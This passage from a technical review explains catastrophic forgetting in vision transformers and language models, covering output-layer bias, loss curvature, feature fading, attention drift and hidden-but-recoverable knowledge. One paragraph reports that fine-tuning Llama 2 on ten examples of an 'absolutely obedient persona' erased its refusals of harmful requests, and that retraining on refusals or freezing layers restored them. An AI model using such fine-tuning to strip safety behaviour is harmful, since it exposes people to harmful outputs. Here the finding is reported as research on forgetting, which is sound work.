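In *Online Continual Learning with Contrastive Vision Transformer*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained several networks with the same replay strategy, 500 stored images and a single pass over CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks. Three of the networks mix attention with convolution.

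| Network | Type | Final accuracy | Forgetting, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | attention | 8.5% | 35.6 |
| LeViT | mixed | 14.6% | 44.5 |
| CoAT | mixed | 13.2% | 47.6 |
| CCT | mixed | 13.9% | 51.1 |
| ResNet-18 | convolutional | 15.7% | 43.8 |

The plain ViT forgot the fewest points, but it also had less accuracy to lose. Calculated from these figures, its peak accuracy on a typical task was about 40%, compared with about 55% for ResNet-18. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the two networks forgot almost the same amount, 42.3 and 42.1 points, and all three mixed networks forgot slightly less. Forgetting in these runs doesn't rise consistently with the use of attention.

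The plain ViT's low accuracy has a simpler explanation. Wang, Liu and colleagues point out in *Continual Learning with Lifelong Vision Transformer* that convolutional networks have built-in assumptions about images, such as that nearby pixels are related. A vision transformer must learn these from data, and a single task often doesn't provide enough.

### Pre-trained vision transformers and the order of tasks

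Pre-training on a large collection removes much of this handicap, so results for small transformers trained from scratch may not apply to pre-trained ones. It doesn't remove the output layer's bias. In the experiment by Kang and colleagues, the output layer still forgot a lot even though the pre-trained transformer beneath it was frozen, so the attention layers couldn't have caused the loss.

ResNet-18 behaves similarly when the whole network trains. Bhat and colleagues fine-tuned one on five CIFAR-100 tasks of 20 classes each, without protection against forgetting. Its final accuracy was 17.5%, which is what it would score if it got 87% of the newest task right and everything else wrong. When they told the model which task each image came from, accuracy rose to 40.5%. Even if it scored perfectly on the last task, it must have averaged at least 25% on the other four, five times chance. The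 network could still partly tell the old classes apart, but it seldom chose them when the new classes were available.

Some recent methods for pre-trained vision transformers try to correct this problem. *Compensating Distribution Drifts in Class-incremental Learning of Pre-trained Vision Transformers* (2025) fine-tunes a transformer on each task in turn by training small added matrices. It stores a Gaussian distribution fitted to each class's features. After each task, it retrains the output layer on artificial features drawn from the distributions of all classes. This resembles balanced fine-tuning but needs no stored images. Because fine-tuning on new tasks also changes the features of old classes, the method has to adjust their stored distributions.

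Task order can change how much a model forgets, though the effect varies with the method. *Parameter Efficient Continual Learning with Dynamic Low-Rank Adaptation* (2025) tested a vision transformer on ten tasks from ImageNet-R, a set of artistic and other unusual pictures of ImageNet classes. The model's final accuracy was 88.8% in the original order and only slightly lower in five other random orders. The method trains small added matrices, which limits how far the model can change, so plain fine-tuning might be more sensitive to order.

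*PatchAdaNet* (2026) compares a transformer and a convolutional version of one design, both with patch encoders pre-trained on other images. On 20 tasks of five classes each, the transformer version scored between 24.0% and 26.2% over five random orders. The convolutional version scored between 20.9% and 24.4% in four orders and 14.2% in the fifth. Both versions fit a new linear classifier after each task, as a linear probe does, so the transformer's steadier results are evidence about its features, not about recency bias in an output layer trained task by task.

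Random orders may also miss the cases that matter most. *Lifelong Learning with Task-Specific Adaptation* (2025) tested three orders of the CIFAR-100 classes with Learning without Forgetting, a method that penalises changes to earlier outputs. Forgetting was clearly worse when each task contained similar classes, such as several kinds of flower, than when the order was random or alphabetical. This is probably because a task unlike the earlier ones changes the features more. If the features were fixed, one would expect this grouping to reduce forgetting, because fewer similar classes in different tasks would compete for shared features.

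### Separate output layers for new and replayed data

Balanced fine-tuning corrects the output layer after the damage. Another design tries to limit the damage during training by giving the model two output layers. In the Contrastive Vision Transformer, which combines attention and convolution, Wang and colleagues train an "injection classifier" only on new images. Its gradients help the body learn features for the new classes, but it plays no part at test time. An "accumulation classifier" trains on both stored and new images and makes the final predictions. Its loss is

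α × (loss on stored images) + β × (loss on new images)

A smaller β reduces how much training on new images suppresses old classes in the layer that makes the predictions. The body can still learn from new images at full strength through the other layer. Because the body is shared, though, new images can still change the features of old ones.

*DKT* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2023) instead divides the output layer by class. Its vision transformer, trained from scratch, has a "stability classifier" for old classes and a "plasticity classifier" for new ones. The stability classifier stays frozen while the model learns a task, so training on new images can't lower the old classes' scores by changing that classifier's weights. The new classes' scores can still rise too far on old images, as in the earlier worked example with frozen weights, so *DKT* adds a fine-tuning stage that trains both classifiers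 to correct the imbalance.

Their model uses binary cross-entropy, which gives each class its own yes-or-no probability without a softmax. The gradient on an absent class's logit still equals that class's probability, so training would lower the logit here too if the weights that produce it were free to change. This effect doesn't depend on classes sharing a softmax.

Wang and colleagues found that adding a second output layer helped their transformer less than it helped ResNet-18, a convolutional network. One would expect the opposite if transformers had a much stronger bias of this kind. On CIFAR-100, the second layer reduced forgetting by 8.4 points in ResNet-18 and 8.0 in the transformer, and raised accuracy by 3.1 and 2.4 points respectively. On TinyImageNet, it reduced forgetting by 8.6 points in ResNet-18 but only 2.6 in the transformer. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because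 the transformer also has a contrastive loss that counteracts the shortage of old images.

These results suggest that the bias is common to classifiers trained on unbalanced data rather than specific to vision transformers. The transformer's usual training recipe may enlarge it, as Yu and colleagues suspected. To isolate any effect of attention, an experiment would have to train both kinds of network with the same loss and augmentation, bring them to equal accuracy on the first classes, and then compare how many images from old classes each network assigns to new classes.

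## How new training alters a Transformer's features and attention

In sequential fine-tuning the body of the network trains along with the output layer, so the features of old images change too. The loss on a new image reaches the body through the output layer, and its gradient with respect to the image's features is

∂L/∂φ(x) = p(1) w(1) + … + p(K) w(K) − w(y)

A training step on an image of a cow therefore moves the image's features towards the weight vector for cow and away from those for horse, cat and dog, in proportion to the probability the model assigns to each. The step changes weights that the model also uses to process images from the old task. The harm to the old task depends on how far those weights move and in which direction.

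### The curvature of the old loss

Let θ stand for all the network's weights at the end of the old task and d for the total change that new training makes to them. If d is small, a Taylor expansion approximates the old task's loss afterwards:

L(θ + d) ≈ L(θ) + g · d + ½ dᵀHd

The gradient g is the slope of the old loss at θ. The Hessian H, the matrix of its second derivatives, measures curvature, or how quickly the slope changes as the weights move. Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, used this expansion to analyse forgetting. If training on the old task has converged, g is close to zero and the quadratic term accounts for nearly all the damage. (Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, rests on the same expansion.)

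In a simplified example, a model has two weights, u and v, and its loss on the old task is 50u² + 0.5v². Training on that task ends at the minimum, u = v = 0, where the slope is zero in both directions. The curvature is 100 along u and 1 along v.

| Update (u, v) | Length | Rise in old loss |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.1) | 0.100 | 0.005 |
| (0.1, 0) | 0.100 | 0.500 |
| (0.03, 0.1) | 0.104 | 0.050 |

The first two updates are equally long, but the second does a hundred times as much damage. In the third, movement along u makes up 8% of the squared length but causes 90% of the damage. Doubling the length of any of these updates would quadruple its damage.

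All three updates leave the first-order term at zero. *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (2026) uses a similar quadratic example to show that an update at right angles to the old gradient can still raise the old loss. Removing only the part of each update that lies along the old gradient therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will keep its performance on the old task.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the rise in the earlier task's loss, ½ λ ‖d‖², where λ is the largest curvature in any direction and d is the change in the weights. On rotated and permuted handwritten digits, this quantity correlated strongly with measured forgetting across many training settings. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) reports a related pattern in language models. SaferDialogues, a safety task that left the model at a point of lower curvature, was also less prone to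 being forgotten than other safety tasks. Both results are correlations, and the settings that change curvature, such as the learning rate, also change how far the weights move.

Forgetting reaches the limit only if the whole update points in the steepest direction. Mirzadeh and colleagues expected this to be rare because an update for a different task should be close to random with respect to the old task's curvature. In a space of millions of weights, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given one.

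Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, found that the updates from training on a new task are far from random. They trained a small vision transformer and two other networks from scratch on ten CIFAR-100 classes, then on ten more, with a new output layer for the second task. Nearly 10% of the squared length of the first update on the second task lay along the steepest 0.06% of directions for the old task. That is roughly 170 times the share expected from a random update, which would be about 0.06%.

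They then compared the actual rise in old loss with the two terms of the expansion. Early in new training, the quadratic term followed the rise closely, while the first-order term captured little of it and sometimes predicted a fall. Random weight changes of the same size barely raised the old loss. Later in training, the quadratic term also underestimated the rise, as expected once the weights have moved too far for a second-order approximation.

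The alignment also appeared when the first task used photographs and the second was judging the sentiment of sentences, so similar images can't fully explain it. Peng and colleagues attribute it to the weights learned on the old task. The gradient on a middle layer depends on the signal from earlier layers and the error passed back through later ones. Training on the old task leaves these layers with a few strong directions, which that task relies on, and they transmit little else. New images pass through the same layers, so most of their gradient falls in those few directions, where the old task's loss is also steep.

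The proof covers only networks without nonlinearities, the first step of new training, and new data made by randomly rotating the old. In that setting, a single-layer network shows no special alignment because no other layers filter its gradient; with more layers, the alignment grows.

Peng and colleagues supported the causal claim with an intervention that kept updates out of these directions in both the forward and the backward pass. In a convolutional network trained on ten CIFAR-100 tasks, backward transfer was −1.4 points, compared with −8.4 for a method that restricted updates in the forward pass only. The updates were about the same length with both methods, so their direction must account for much of the improvement.

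### How single features fade, overlap or become unreadable

Curvature predicts how much the old loss rises but not what happens to the network's knowledge of fur or wheels. *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, by Masip and colleagues, describes the same damage in terms of individual features. It assumes that each pattern the network recognises has its own direction, so that the full feature vector of an image is a weighted sum:

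φ(x) = f(1) v(1) + f(2) v(2) + …

Here f(i) is how strongly pattern i is present in the image, and v(i) is the vector that represents it. New training can rotate v(i) or change its length. A network usually represents more patterns than it has dimensions, an arrangement called superposition, so some of these vectors must overlap. The capacity of a feature measures how exclusively it occupies its direction:

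C(i) = (v(i) · v(i))² / (sum over all j of (v(i) · v(j))²)

The sum includes i itself, so capacity lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the feature vector for fur is (1, 0) and the one for wheels is (0, 1). Their dot product is zero and both have a capacity of 1. If training rotates wheels to (0.6, 0.8), the dot product rises to 0.6 and both capacities fall to 1 / (1 + 0.36) = 0.74. If fur then shrinks to half its length, its capacity falls to 0.41 and the capacity of wheels rises to 0.92.

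Features can also keep their full capacity while later layers misread them, as in the earlier example of cat and dog features that swapped places.

Later layers can make up for a feature's lost capacity when there are no more features than dimensions, so Masip and colleagues' claim that they can't is too strong. For example, if fur is at (1, 0) and wheels at (0.6, 0.8), the weights (1, −0.75) still read fur perfectly, because they give 1 for fur and 0 for wheels. With a third feature in the same two dimensions, no set of weights can generally cancel both of the others. Low capacity therefore indicates deep forgetting only when the representation has more features than dimensions, as it probably does in a trained network.

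#### The update rule

To work out when new training damages a feature, Masip and colleagues use a simplified model with one output, w · φ(x), and squared-error loss. On average, a step of size η on the new task changes the vector of feature i by

Δv(i) = −η [sum over j of (w · v(j)) m(i,j) − β(i)] w

The term m(i,j) is the average of f(i) × f(j) over the new images, and β(i) is the average of f(i) times the target. The bracket is the average of f(i) times the prediction error. Every feature that is active while the model makes errors therefore moves along the new task's output weights w, regardless of its role in the old task.

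In the best case, a feature never occurs in the new images, so f(i) is always zero and plain gradient descent doesn't move the feature's vector. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step, can still make the feature fade.

In the worst case, the two tasks share a feature that has opposite meanings in each. Suppose the feature for fur is the vector (1, 0) and the old task's weights are (1, 0), which gives a score of 1. The new task's weights start at (0.5, 0.5), so its prediction for an image with fur is 0.5. If the target is −1, the error is 1.5, and a gradient step with a learning rate of 0.2 moves the fur vector to (0.85, −0.15). This lowers the old task's score to 0.85. If the target is +1 instead, the error is −0.5, the fur vector moves to (1.05, 0.05), and the old task's score rises to 1.05.

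Simulations complicate this ranking. When tasks shared all their features, the average forgetting score, where 1 is total loss, was 0.33 if the features had opposite meanings and 0.21 if they had identical ones. It was highest, at 0.36, when the old features were present in the new data but irrelevant to the new targets. Masip and colleagues suggest that this is because maintaining those features does not help with the new task. When tasks shared no features, forgetting was close to zero. The simulations set feature overlap and meaning directly, so within the model these factors cause the differences in forgetting.

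When the meanings were identical, a newly fitted linear probe lost almost no accuracy. The feature vectors had grown longer, so the old output weights, fitted to shorter vectors, gave scores that were too high. When the meanings were opposite, the vectors also grew longer, but the probe lost accuracy because training had changed which features interfered with each other.

An earlier experiment on real images supports this. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) blended the images and labels of a second task with those of the first in varying proportions, and forgetting peaked at an intermediate mixture. Very similar tasks reinforce each other's features, and the network uses separate features for very different tasks if it has learned to represent them separately.

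Strong features seem to survive overlap better than weak ones. In *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on artificial data with known features and tracked the length r of each feature's vector. They measured a feature's overlap, S, as the sum of the squared projections of the other features' vectors onto its direction. The features that shrank fastest were both weak and heavily overlapped. The capacity formula becomes C = r² / (r² + S). With S = 1, a feature of length 2 has a capacity of 0.8, and one of length 0.5 has a capacity of 0.2. Their equation for shrinkage describes a statistical relationship. Their training also included replay, so the pattern may differ in sequential fine-tuning without replay.

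#### A vision transformer on five tasks

Nobody knows a real network's features in advance, so Masip and colleagues estimated them with a crosscoder. This is a network that takes several models' internal vectors for the same image and rewrites them as a sparse combination of shared units. Each model has its own decoder, which holds a vector for every unit. Comparing a unit's vectors across saved copies of one model shows how a feature rotates or fades.

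Researchers trained a six-block vision transformer from scratch on CIFAR-10, two classes at a time, with a separate output layer for each task. The first task was dogs and trucks, and the second was cats and cars. They repeated the experiment with four random seeds, and fitted each crosscoder to the copies of the model saved after each of the five tasks. For each task, they tracked the five features that best predicted its labels and that its output layer relied on most.

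Accuracy on each task fell as the model learned later ones. Overlap between the key features changed little, but their vectors grew longer while the model learned the task and became shorter later. However, the first task's features grew stronger after the second task, probably because dogs and trucks share many features with cats and cars. The features remained active on the images of all five tasks while their relation to the labels changed, which is close to the worst case above. Many of the first task's key features responded to backgrounds such as asphalt or grass.

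To test whether misreading caused the loss, Masip and colleagues built a new output layer from the current feature vectors, weighted by their original importance. This should have restored accuracy if the features had only rotated. It restored accuracy on the first task but helped only marginally on the others, so they concluded that fading was the main cause.

The intervention makes simple misreading an unlikely explanation, but the case for fading depends on ruling out other explanations. A vector that shrinks without overlapping others loses no capacity, and a linear probe could still read it. Any errors in the crosscoder's estimates also carry over into the rebuilt layer, and crosscoders can find different features from one run to the next.

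When all tasks shared one output layer, the features faded less sharply and overlapped more. In this setup, the update rule has an extra term for the old classes. The loss lowers the old classes' logits on new images, and likewise pushes any feature active in those images away from the old classes' weight vectors. The comparison comes from two case studies on one small transformer, so it can't establish how general the difference is.

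Fading and overlap concern single features, but the internal representations of old inputs can also shift together. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) reports such a shift in a Transformer's representations of old facts, which matters for whether the knowledge can still be recovered.

### Which layers change most

The first detailed evidence on where forgetting happens came from convolutional networks. Ramasesh and colleagues trained three types of these networks on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, with a separate output layer for each task. They compared each layer before and after the second task using centred kernel alignment, which scores the similarity of two sets of internal vectors from 0 to 1. The layers near the output changed most, while the layers near the input stayed similar.

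This similarity score alone can't show whether a change does harm. It ignores rotation and overall scale, so it would stay at 1 if the features for cats and dogs swapped places. A layer can also change substantially in ways that don't affect the old task.

After training on the second task, Ramasesh and colleagues reset some layers to their earlier weights and kept the rest. Resetting the layers nearest the output raised accuracy on the first task far more than resetting those nearest the input, so changes in the later layers caused much of the loss. In a separate test, freezing the first few layers hardly reduced accuracy on the second task, so the network could learn it without changing them.

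In vision transformers, the changes may not be confined to the later layers. In Masip and colleagues' study, the key features in two earlier layers gained capacity as the model learned new tasks, while those in the last layer lost it. *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1). AstroVink* (2026) describes a transformer that detects gravitational lenses, galaxies whose gravity bends the light of objects behind them. When training moved from simulated to real telescope images, the final blocks changed strongly, but the first two also changed considerably. A linear probe on those early blocks did not yet separate lenses from other objects. Neither study tested the effect of resetting the layers, so the early changes may be harmless to the old task.

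### Attention drift

In a Transformer, the features also depend on where each block attends. Suppose the class token's attention score is 2 for a patch showing a cat's head and 0 for a patch of background. After the softmax, the cat patch has 88% of the weight and the background 12%. If later training changes the query and key matrices so that the scores become 1 and 1.5, the cat patch has only 38%. The class token's summary of the image now comes mostly from the background, even if the vectors for both patches have not changed.

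Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Retention for Continual Learning with Vision Transformers*, call this attention drift and consider it a primary source of forgetting. They take images from the first task and compute each one's attention map twice, once with the model saved after that task and once with the model saved after task t. Then

drift = ‖map after task t − map after task 1‖ / ‖map after task 1‖

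where the double bars are the square root of the summed squares of the entries. In the two-patch example, drift is about 80%. After ten tasks, Lu and colleagues measured 25.9% with sequential fine-tuning and 6.0% with their method. On its own, the first figure shows only that drift accompanies forgetting.

Their method tries to prevent the drift without storing old images. After each task, it traces attention from the class token back to the patches by multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers, after adding the identity matrix to each to account for residual connections. It sorts the values and sets a threshold where their steep rise levels off. A mask assigns 0 to patches above the threshold and 1 to the others. Averaging these masks over images and earlier tasks gives values between 0 and 1.

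During the next task, the mask M multiplies the gradient on the attention scores A, entry by entry, before that gradient reaches the weights. For the query matrix, with X the tokens entering the layer and K their keys,

∇W(query) = Xᵀ (∇A ⊙ M) K / √d

The key matrix has a corresponding rule, and for the value matrix the mask multiplies the attention weights. Adam's rescaling would partly undo the masking, so Lu and colleagues compute Adam's step from the unmasked gradient, then shrink each entry of the step in the same proportion as the mask shrank that entry of the gradient.

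The method protects positions in the image rather than objects. If earlier cats usually appeared in the centre, it suppresses learning from the centre of new images, whatever appears there. This only approximates the aim of keeping attention on old images unchanged.

The gains over sequential fine-tuning are still large. The model was a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, and DomainNet includes drawings and paintings as well as photographs.

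| Benchmark | Sequential: accuracy | Sequential: forgetting | With masks: accuracy | With masks: forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R, 10 tasks | 49.4% | 44.3 | 81.2% | 4.8 |
| ImageNet-R, 20 tasks | 39.6% | 54.0 | 79.4% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 52.9% | 49.2 | 90.9% | 3.9 |
| DomainNet, 10 tasks | 44.1% | 59.4 | 83.9% | 7.0 |

Accuracy rose by 37 points on average. With 100 tasks on DomainNet it rose from 8.9% to 62.4%, though forgetting was still 25.6 points.

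The baseline is milder than ordinary sequential fine-tuning. It trains only the query, key and value matrices and the output layer, and freezes the rest of the pre-trained transformer. Each task also has its own output layer, and the model joins them all at test time. The comparison therefore doesn't measure how much more the model would forget if its feed-forward layers were trained too. Training those layers can also be a good way to learn new tasks. When *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025) compared training different components on five tasks in turn, updating only part of the feed-forward layers gave the best overall performance on those tasks.

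A control experiment by Lu and colleagues weakens their explanation. In one run they masked the same number of positions at random, and in another they masked the positions that had received little attention. The last column below is calculated from the other two with the earlier formula for average accuracy, treating forgetting as negative backward transfer.

| Masked positions, ImageNet-R, 10 tasks | Final accuracy | Forgetting | Accuracy just after learning |
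|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% | 44.3 | about 89% |
| Low attention | 69.6% | 7.6 | about 76% |
| Random | 73.3% | 4.2 | about 77% |
| High attention | 81.2% | 4.8 | about 86% |

Random masks gave three quarters of the accuracy improvement that the attention masks gave, and almost nine tenths of it on DomainNet. In both cases they led to slightly less forgetting than the attention masks. Masking the attended positions instead of random ones therefore seems to help the model learn new tasks, not retain old ones.

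Lu and colleagues suggest that masks placed elsewhere help because the unattended regions of one class overlap the attended regions of another. A simpler possibility is that any such mask helps by shrinking the updates, since the loss on old tasks rises with the square of the update size. The masks also restrict the value matrices, which affect what a patch contributes but not how much attention it gets in that layer. The experiment is causal evidence that limiting changes to these three matrices prevents forgetting, but it doesn't isolate attention drift as the reason.

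### Loss of locality

Attention can also spread out. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Preserving Locality in Vision Transformers for Class Incremental Learning*, measured how far apart the patches are that attend to each other. For each attention head, with N patches,

nonlocality = (1/N) × sum over i and j of (attention of patch i to patch j) × (distance from i to j)

A patch that gives half its attention to itself and half to a patch four positions away contributes 2. A layer's measure is the average over its heads, and a lower value means more local attention.

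Zheng and colleagues trained ConViT, a vision transformer with a built-in preference for nearby patches, from scratch on successive groups of CIFAR-100 classes. After each task they compared it with a model trained jointly on all the classes so far. As the tasks accumulated, nonlocality (how far attention reaches across the image) rose in most layers, especially the deeper ones. It was always lower under joint training. The rise occurred even though the incremental model could replay 2,000 stored images, which gives some protection against forgetting.

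They believe that local patterns, such as edges and textures, are useful for many tasks, and that a model gradually loses them as it is trained on its current task. The trend fits this account but doesn't prove it. Wider attention could cause forgetting, or both could result from training on a narrow set of classes.

To test the idea, they made the attention score between two patches depend on their relative position as well as their content. At the start of training the content part has a weight of only about 0.02 in the best runs, so the position part dominates and favours nearby patches. With this change, nonlocality rose more slowly. On ten CIFAR-100 tasks, final accuracy increased from 63.1% to 65.3% and forgetting fell from 12.5 to 11.2 points. With twenty tasks of five classes, accuracy hardly changed, at 60.2% and 60.4%.

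Although this is an intervention, it changes how the model learns from the first task onwards, so the gain could come from better features in general. On ImageNet-100 split into ten tasks, final accuracy rose by one point, but forgetting also rose, from 14.4 to 16.2 points. More local attention can therefore improve a model's accuracy without reducing forgetting.

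## When old knowledge is hidden rather than erased

Language models can fail to produce facts and behaviours that they still retain, much like the shallow forgetting that a linear probe reveals in image classifiers. Researchers test for this by trying to recover the lost answers.

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) offered an early explanation in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*. They suggest that a language model infers the task from the prompt, and that fine-tuning skews this inference towards the tasks in the new data. A different prompt can then restore an ability that seemed lost.

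### Old answers that return after retraining

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, use the term "spurious forgetting" for a fall in performance without a matching loss of knowledge. In one example, Llama 2 7B Chat at first resisted every harmful request in a safety test. After they fine-tuned it on ten examples that gave it an absolutely obedient persona, its safety score fell from 100% to 0%. They then trained it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals, and the score rose to about 99%.

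Refusal is a fairly uniform habit, so the ten refusals might have taught it again. Facts allow a stricter test, because one person's birthday gives no clue to another's. Zheng and colleagues invented 200,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birthday, a university and an employer. They trained a small Transformer from scratch on biographies of 100,000 of them. In task 0, the model learned to answer questions about people it had already read about, so it had to learn the question format but no new facts. In task 1, it learned to answer the same kinds of question about 20,000 unfamiliar people.

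Within the first 150 of 62,500 training steps on task 1, accuracy on task 0 fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To test whether the model had lost the facts, the researchers saved copies of it at many points in training. They trained each copy for one epoch on half of the task 0 questions and tested it on the other half. A copy that had lost the facts in that other half would score close to zero. The copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and the copy from the end of task 1 scored 96%, so almost all of the drop in accuracy came from losing access to the facts rather than losing the facts themselves.

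This recovery used questions about tens of thousands of people, so it can diagnose hidden knowledge but needs too much data to be an easy repair. The effect also depends on the size of the new task. When each task added only 20 or 200 people, the model forgot little.

Zheng and colleagues attribute the collapse to a loss of "task alignment", the model's ability to apply its knowledge to a given task. The first 150 steps changed the weights in nearly the same directions as training on task 0 had, which suggests they were undoing its effects. Later steps changed the bottom layers in almost perpendicular directions. But both tasks used the same question format, so it isn't obvious what alignment the model had to undo.

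### Freezing the bottom layers

The bottom layers seemed to be involved, so Zheng and colleagues froze them and the input embeddings during task 1. In some runs they also stopped training once accuracy on task 1 passed 99%.

| Training on task 1 | Task 0 accuracy | Task 1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All layers | 11.2% | 99.9% |
| Bottom 8 layers frozen | 39.7% | 99.9% |
| Bottom 8 layers frozen, early stop | 42.5% | 99.9% |
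| Bottom 7 layers frozen, early stop | 44.2% | 99.9% |

Freezing layers roughly quadrupled accuracy on task 0, to 44.2%, without any old data. But even the model with no frozen layers had kept enough knowledge to score 96% after retraining, so freezing reached less than half of the recoverable accuracy. Replaying 20% of the old data raised accuracy to 76.9%.

On larger models, the best number of layers to freeze depended on how much the model had to learn from the new tasks. In the safety test, freezing six layers cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 99.8% to 1.2%. On a series of ten fact-editing tasks, the success rate of the edits was 62.5% with no layers frozen, 51.5% with six frozen, and 70.9% with a single layer frozen after the first task.

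These results seem to conflict with those from convolutional networks, where Ramasesh and colleagues found that changes near the output caused most of the forgetting. But the experiments differ in method as well as architecture. Ramasesh and colleagues reset layers after training, whereas freezing layers during training changes how the others learn. Zheng and colleagues argue that small shifts in the bottom layers add up as they pass through the layers above. Their proof, for a simplified network of linear layers, sets an upper limit on the total shift that grows with the number of layers that change. Freezing any layers would lower that limit, so the evidence for freezing the bottom ones in particular comes mainly from the experiments.

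### Collapse, recovery and erosion

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, by Palit and colleagues, explains more specifically what hides the facts. It also uses invented biographies, but it controls which answers the old and new facts share.

The researchers trained a small Transformer on facts about two groups of 2,000 people, A and B, at the same time. For each attribute, they had randomly split the possible answers into two halves, using the first for group A and the second for group B. Once the model could recall every fact, they fine-tuned it on 500 new people whose answers all came from B's half, without replaying any old facts.

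In a model with ordinary feed-forward layers, recall of A fell to 53% by step 30, rose back to 93% and then slowly declined to 75%. Since the new data contained no facts about A, the recovery must have come from knowledge that survived the early drop. Recall of B barely changed during that drop. When the new answers came from both halves, there was no early drop, and recall of the old facts declined slowly to 94% after 1,000 steps.

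In a version without feed-forward layers, recall of A fell as low as 12%. Even then, for 86% of the facts in A, the model ranked the correct answer first among the answers in A's half. As an invented example, suppose the model gives Boston, the correct city, a logit of 5, Denver 2 and Paris 1, where Boston and Denver are in A's half of the answers and Paris is in B's. If fine-tuning adds 6 to every answer in B's half, Paris rises to 7 and becomes the top answer. Boston still scores 3 points more than Denver, and subtracting the 6 would make Boston the top answer again.

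### Why the old facts move together

Palit and colleagues reproduced the three phases in a minimal model with two weight matrices. Each fact has a key, which represents the question, and a value, which is its answer. The key of fact i is

k(i) = √α μ + √(1 − α) e(i)

where μ is a direction common to all facts, e(i) is a random direction specific to one fact, and α sets how much the keys share. In the biographies, the shared part corresponds to common wording such as "The hometown of … is", and the specific part to the name.

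The first matrix turns the key into a hidden state, h(i) = W₁k(i). Normalisation then rescales the hidden state to a fixed length, and the second matrix, W₂, turns the result into a logit for each possible answer.

Let δ(b) be the gradient of the loss on new fact b with respect to its hidden state. A training step of size η on n new facts changes W₁ by −(η/n) times the sum of δ(b)k(b)ᵀ. Multiplying this change by the key of an old fact a gives the movement of that fact's hidden state:

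Δh(a) = −(η/n) × sum over b of (k(b) · k(a)) δ(b) ≈ −η α δ̄

Here δ̄ is the average of δ(b) over the new facts. The approximation holds because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so the dot product of any two keys is about α. The right-hand side no longer depends on a, so all old hidden states move by the same vector.

This common shift is large only if the errors on the new facts push the model in the same direction. At the start of fine-tuning, the model spreads its predictions for new people over both halves of the answers, but the correct answers all lie in B's half, so the errors all push towards that half. If the correct answers come from both halves, most of this push cancels out.

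The common shift also develops much faster than the model learns individual facts. The error on one new fact affects its own hidden state with a weight of about 1/n, while the average error affects every hidden state with a weight of α. In the minimal model, with n = 128 new facts and α = 0.5, the second weight is 64 times the first.

The downward push on the output weights of absent classes contributes little to the collapse, because the weights for A's answers changed by only about 5% during it. Most of the change is in the hidden states that those weights multiply.

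### How normalisation withdraws the shift

After normalisation, a larger common shift leaves a smaller fact-specific part in each hidden state. Let s be the length of the shift and σ the length of the fact-specific part before normalisation. Rescaling the hidden state to length 1 gives the specific part a length of σ / √(s² + σ²). If σ is 1, this falls from 1 with no shift to 0.71 when s = 1 and 0.32 when s = 3.

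Early in fine-tuning, this shrinkage lowers the loss on the new facts, because their specific parts still lead the model to confident wrong answers. Training therefore increases the shift. Once the model has learned the new facts, their specific parts lead it to the right answers, so shrinking them raises the loss and training reduces the shift. Because the old hidden states had moved with the new ones, they also move back, and most of the facts in A become readable again.

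With simplifying assumptions, Palit and colleagues express this as an equation for the speed at which the shift grows:

ds/dt = α√d σ (σ m₁ − s m₂) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

where d is the number of dimensions. The margin m₁ measures how far the shared direction favours the correct new answers over the model's current predictions, and m₂ measures the same for the specific parts. At first m₂ is negative, so the shift grows. The shared direction can move predictions into B's half but can't choose the right answer within it, so m₁ soon falls to nearly zero. When m₂ becomes positive, the bracket turns negative and the shift shrinks.

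Removing each ingredient from the minimal model supports this account. With less overlap between keys, or with new answers spread over both halves, only gradual forgetting remained. Without normalisation, recall of A collapsed and never recovered. The equation then reduces to ds/dt = α m₁, which has no term that could reverse the shift.

The recovery is incomplete for several reasons. The pull that reverses the shift weakens as the errors on the new facts disappear, so some of the shift can remain. The output weights also stay biased towards the new answers, and freezing them raised the recovered accuracy from 56% to 61%. Finally, every new fact moves the old hidden states slightly, and each one differently, because the parts of the hidden states specific to each fact are not exactly perpendicular. Nothing reverses these small movements, so they build up and cause the erosion.

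Preventing the collapse doesn't prevent lasting forgetting. When Palit and colleagues removed the shared direction from every update in the minimal model, the collapse disappeared, but after 5,000 steps the model recalled 45% of A, compared with 51% without the intervention.

### Subtracting the shift in a Transformer

To test the explanation in the small Transformer, the researchers measured how far the logits for each old fact had moved from their values before fine-tuning. They split this change into an average over all facts in A about the same attribute and a remainder specific to each fact. Subtracting the average removed the collapse. In the model with feed-forward layers, recall at the lowest point rose from 53% to 99%, and only the slow erosion remained.

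Keeping only the average change produced a shallower collapse and a recovery. Without the average change, there is no collapse. The average change brings many old answers close to losing, and the changes specific to each fact make some of them lose, so the full collapse requires both.

The timing also fits the account. In the version without feed-forward layers, the lowest point came anywhere from step 34 to step 100, depending on the learning rate and batch size, but the model had always learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts by then. With a quarter as many new people, it had learned 89%, so the turning point doesn't come at a fixed accuracy on the new facts.

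Restoring groups of weights to their earlier values showed how much each group contributed to the shift. In the model with feed-forward layers, those layers accounted for 46% of the shift, the value and output matrices of attention for 47%, and the query and key matrices for only 3%. The collapse therefore came mainly from changes in the information the layers produced about each fact, and changes in where the model attended explain little of it.

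### Removing one direction from a pre-trained model

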